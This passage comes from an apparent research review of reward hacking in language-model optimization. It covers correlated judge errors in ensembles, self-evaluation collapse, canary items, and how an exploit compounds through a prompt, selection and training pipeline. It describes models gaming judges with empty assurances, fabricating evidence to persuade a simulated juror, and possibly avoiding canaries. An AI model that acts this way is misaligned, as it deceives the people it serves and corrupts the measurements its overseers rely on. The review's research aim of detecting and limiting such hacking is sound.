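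A cap on prompt edits limits only the text, and does so loosely, since one edit can replace a large block and many small edits can add up. It still makes each change easier to review and reduces how many test answers the optimizer can copy into the prompt at once. Wahi also recommends measuring how far the outputs drift, but reports no test of whether limiting that drift reduces hacking.

Stopping early is another limit, but choosing when to stop takes separate measurements of true reward, as HedgeTune does for best-of-N.

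### Do several judges make a score harder to hack?

If several scorers make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested this with reward models, in both reinforcement learning and the reranking of finished outputs. Ensembles reduced reward hacking compared with single reward models. They worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked against every ensemble because all its members made similar errors.

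Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this limit by splitting each judge's error on a response into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ specific to judge $j$. For $J$ judges whose own errors are independent and equally large,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

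Adding judges reduces only the errors specific to each judge, not the error they share. Disagreement among the judges also depends only on those individual errors, so a panel can agree closely on a response that all its members overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the panel's own scores can detect the shared error. If every judge gives a response an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if the response were one point better.

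*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to true reward on the base model's outputs, the gains from optimizing it carry over to true reward. It also derives how quickly averaging reward models brings this about. Any error the models share limits how close their average can get to true reward.

**How correlated are judges' errors?** If the errors of $J$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their judgments is about as reliable as averaging those of $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured $\rho$ on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The table compares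 other panels on a common set of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
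| Frontier and open-weight | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was the most accurate, but its members shared so many mistakes that three judges gave little more information than one. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Mixing in weaker open-weight models added more independent information but slightly lowered accuracy. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

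*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, all nine were wrong on 51, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every dataset.

**What happens when an optimizer exploits the judges' shared errors?** Both studies used ordinary responses, but an optimizer tends to select responses that the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab ran best-of-32 on school math problems with a very small language model and five judges. Averaging the five judges' scores raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, and the chosen responses were less overrated. The panel still picked a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, though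 about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32 responses. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

The shared errors showed up more severely in training. In Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned school math without seeing the right answers. Its reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that their answer was the only logical conclusion.

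A panel of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the same collapse. The model found phrases that most of the panel accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the true answer on a small fraction of the training problems. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. So few answers may have been enough because the reward is the log of the probability the evaluator gives to an answer being correct. An evaluator shown the right answer might give a wrong one a 0.1% chance, for a reward of $\ln 0.001 \approx -6.9$, while a right answer gets almost 0. If most hacked answers to the other problems already score near 0, those problems produce much smaller updates. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but the experiment suggests that a few reliable labels can protect training better than adding several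 judges with the same weakness.

### Checks outside the score

A held-out evaluator stops being independent if the developer keeps using its results to choose prompts or checkpoints, so Wahi recommends keeping a final test set that the developer has not used for any earlier decision.

An evaluator can give misleading results even if it was kept out of optimization. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math solutions but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite responses. Whether an optimizer seemed to be hacking could therefore depend on which judge the researchers had held out. With only one held-out judge, researchers also can't distinguish random noise in that judge from an error shared by the whole panel. A second held-out measure can separate the two, but only if its errors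 are unrelated to the first one's. An exact answer checker and a language model are more likely to meet that condition than two similar models.

A canary is a test item that reveals a specific failure. In the production system Wahi describes, the answer stored as correct for a canary is deliberately wrong, so a model that does the task honestly should fail it. A pass suggests the model has seen the stored answers, though a badly written item or a bug in the scorer could also explain it.

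A few canaries can miss occasional cheating. If a model copies the stored answer on a random 10% of items, five canaries catch it with probability $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. A model that recognizes canaries could avoid them. Canaries also give little protection against exploits that don't involve stored answers, such as using vocabulary that a judge favors. Wahi proposes using the same items to monitor a trained model or a best-of-N system.

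**Review of prompt changes.** In Wahi's system, automatic checks can reject a prompt change that a language-model reviewer approved, and tests run after the change can reveal damage the reviewer missed. Of these reviews, prompt sanitization has the strongest experimental support, though it doesn't always remove the whole hack.

### One exploit through a pipeline

Developers often combine methods. They optimize a prompt, sample several responses with it, keep the best, and later train the model on those responses. Wahi warns that each stage can strengthen an exploit from the previous one. No published experiment appears to have followed an exploit through all three stages, but a simple calculation shows how it could grow stronger.

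Suppose a judge overrates responses that open with a stock phrase and otherwise scores all responses the same. The base model uses the phrase in one response in 1,000. An optimized prompt raises that to one in ten, and best-of-8 then returns a response with the phrase whenever any of the eight has it.

| Stage | Share of responses with the phrase | KL from the previous stage (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
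|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | – | 0 |
| Optimized prompt | 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Best-of-8 with that prompt | 57% | 0.67 | 3.25 |
| Model trained to imitate the result | 57% | 0 | 3.25 |

Without the optimized prompt, best-of-8 would have returned the phrase on only 0.8% of requests. The last row assumes that training with the original prompt teaches the model to copy the selected responses perfectly. The model will then use the phrase more than half the time, even after the developer deletes the optimized prompt and stops using best-of-N. If the developer applies best-of-8 again, the phrase will appear in 99.9% of answers.

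The first two steps add up to 1.04 nats, but the final distribution is 3.25 nats from the base model. To see why, call the base, prompted and selected distributions $\pi_0$, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The last term averages the same quantity as the KL divergence of the first step, but over responses from $\pi_2$ rather than $\pi_1$. The phrase is nearly six times as common in responses from $\pi_2$, so the hundredfold increase caused by the prompt contributes much more to the average.

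The best-of-N formula still holds, but only relative to the prompted model that supplied the candidates. A developer who measures the selection step against that model gets 0.67 nats and may think the change is small. If each stage has a limit on how much it can multiply a response's probability, those limits can safely be combined by multiplying them, but prompts have no such limit. Testing the whole pipeline against the original model avoids the problem.

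### Can a good prompt protect reinforcement learning?

Prompts can also serve as a safeguard during training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) tested how long that protection lasts in small Qwen models trained to argue for the prosecution in historical criminal trials. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

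With a skeptical juror, 100 steps of training increased the 4-billion-parameter model's average effect on the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabricated ones.

The researchers then added definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies to the prompt. Before training, this reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per trial by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training first on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini reduced the number by 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively. Both models soon returned to unacceptable strategies under reinforcement learning, though the versions trained on clean examples stayed somewhat better behaved. The models sometimes listed a strategy as forbidden in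 their reasoning just before using it in their argument.

The prompt made hacking rarer at the start but did not change the reward for it. Anthropic's inoculation prompting also did not stop the cheating itself.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable strategy that a judge model found. After 200 steps, such strategies had fallen by 57% and 55% in the two models, but the effect on the juror had grown by only 27% and 26%. Starting from the clean examples improved this trade-off. The reductions may be overstated, because the same judge model applied the penalty and counted the strategies afterwards, so it would have counted arguments that fooled it as honest.

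Teaching the models to recognize fabrications hardly helped. They became almost perfect at identifying false claims in a separate test but still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

### What happens when training absorbs a search or a prompt?

**Search.** *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* describes DAV, which alternates between searching for high-scoring images and training the generator to imitate them, starting each new search from the updated generator. The researchers optimized an aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used ImageReward only for evaluation. DRaFT trains the weights by backpropagating the reward. The table shows results for DDPO and DRaFT from just before they collapsed.

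| Method | Aesthetic score (optimized) | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV plus a final search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

Storing a search in the weights thus did less damage than two standard training methods, even at a higher proxy reward. The researchers attribute this to DAV's use of imitation, which pushes the generator to cover all the good images the search found, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on one type. DAV may still have hacked the reward, because the aesthetic score rose by almost half while ImageReward barely moved, and no people rated the images.

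The order of the steps can also matter. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines reward training with a different kind of distillation, which teaches a fast image generator to match a slower one. Reward training after distillation produced high rewards but images that followed their prompts poorly. Continuing the distillation during reward training reduced the problem, apparently because matching the slower model kept the faster one's images closer to normal.

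**Prompts.** In *P^2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used optimized prompts to help a model learn math problems it almost always failed. They used GEPA to search for prompts that led to correct solutions, then trained the model to produce those solutions from the original question alone. On one training set, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 63.0% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 54.8% for ordinary GRPO.

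In a separate comparison, training the model with the prompts still in place reached only 55.6%, compared with 65.2% for the full method and 60.5% for GRPO, because the model had come to depend on prompts that were missing from the test. Lu and colleagues also found that training could collapse late if the model learned from words that were far more or less likely with the prompt than without it, so they excluded those words from the updates.

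The reward compared final answers with known solutions, which left little room for hacking, and the study didn't test for it. With a faulty judge, the same process could train a prompted exploit into the weights. Excluding extreme words might not prevent this, because small changes multiply over a phrase. If each of five words becomes ten times as likely, the whole phrase becomes 100,000 times as likely.

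### Best-of-N after training

Training can also make later selection less useful. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. The chance that a single program solved a competition problem rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. But the chance that at least one of 128 programs solved it fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, because the model had become very unlikely to produce some rare correct solutions.

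Their remedy, max@k training, rewards a response according to the best score in each group of $k$ responses that contains it. A risky approach that succeeds once in ten tries has a low average score, but 128 tries will almost certainly include a success, so max@k training can still reinforce it. On the same competition problems, the expected best score among 128 programs rose from 0.710 for the original model to 0.718 after max@k training. On a set of basic Python tasks, it rose from 0.619 to 0.710. The average score of a single program also improved.

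When tests are reliable, max@k training and best-of-N work together. With a faulty scorer, max@k training would also create an incentive to preserve rare exploits, since one very high score can determine the whole group's reward. Ordinary training might discard such an exploit if most attempts at it fail. Bagirov and colleagues measured only test results, so whether max@k training increases hacking is still unknown.
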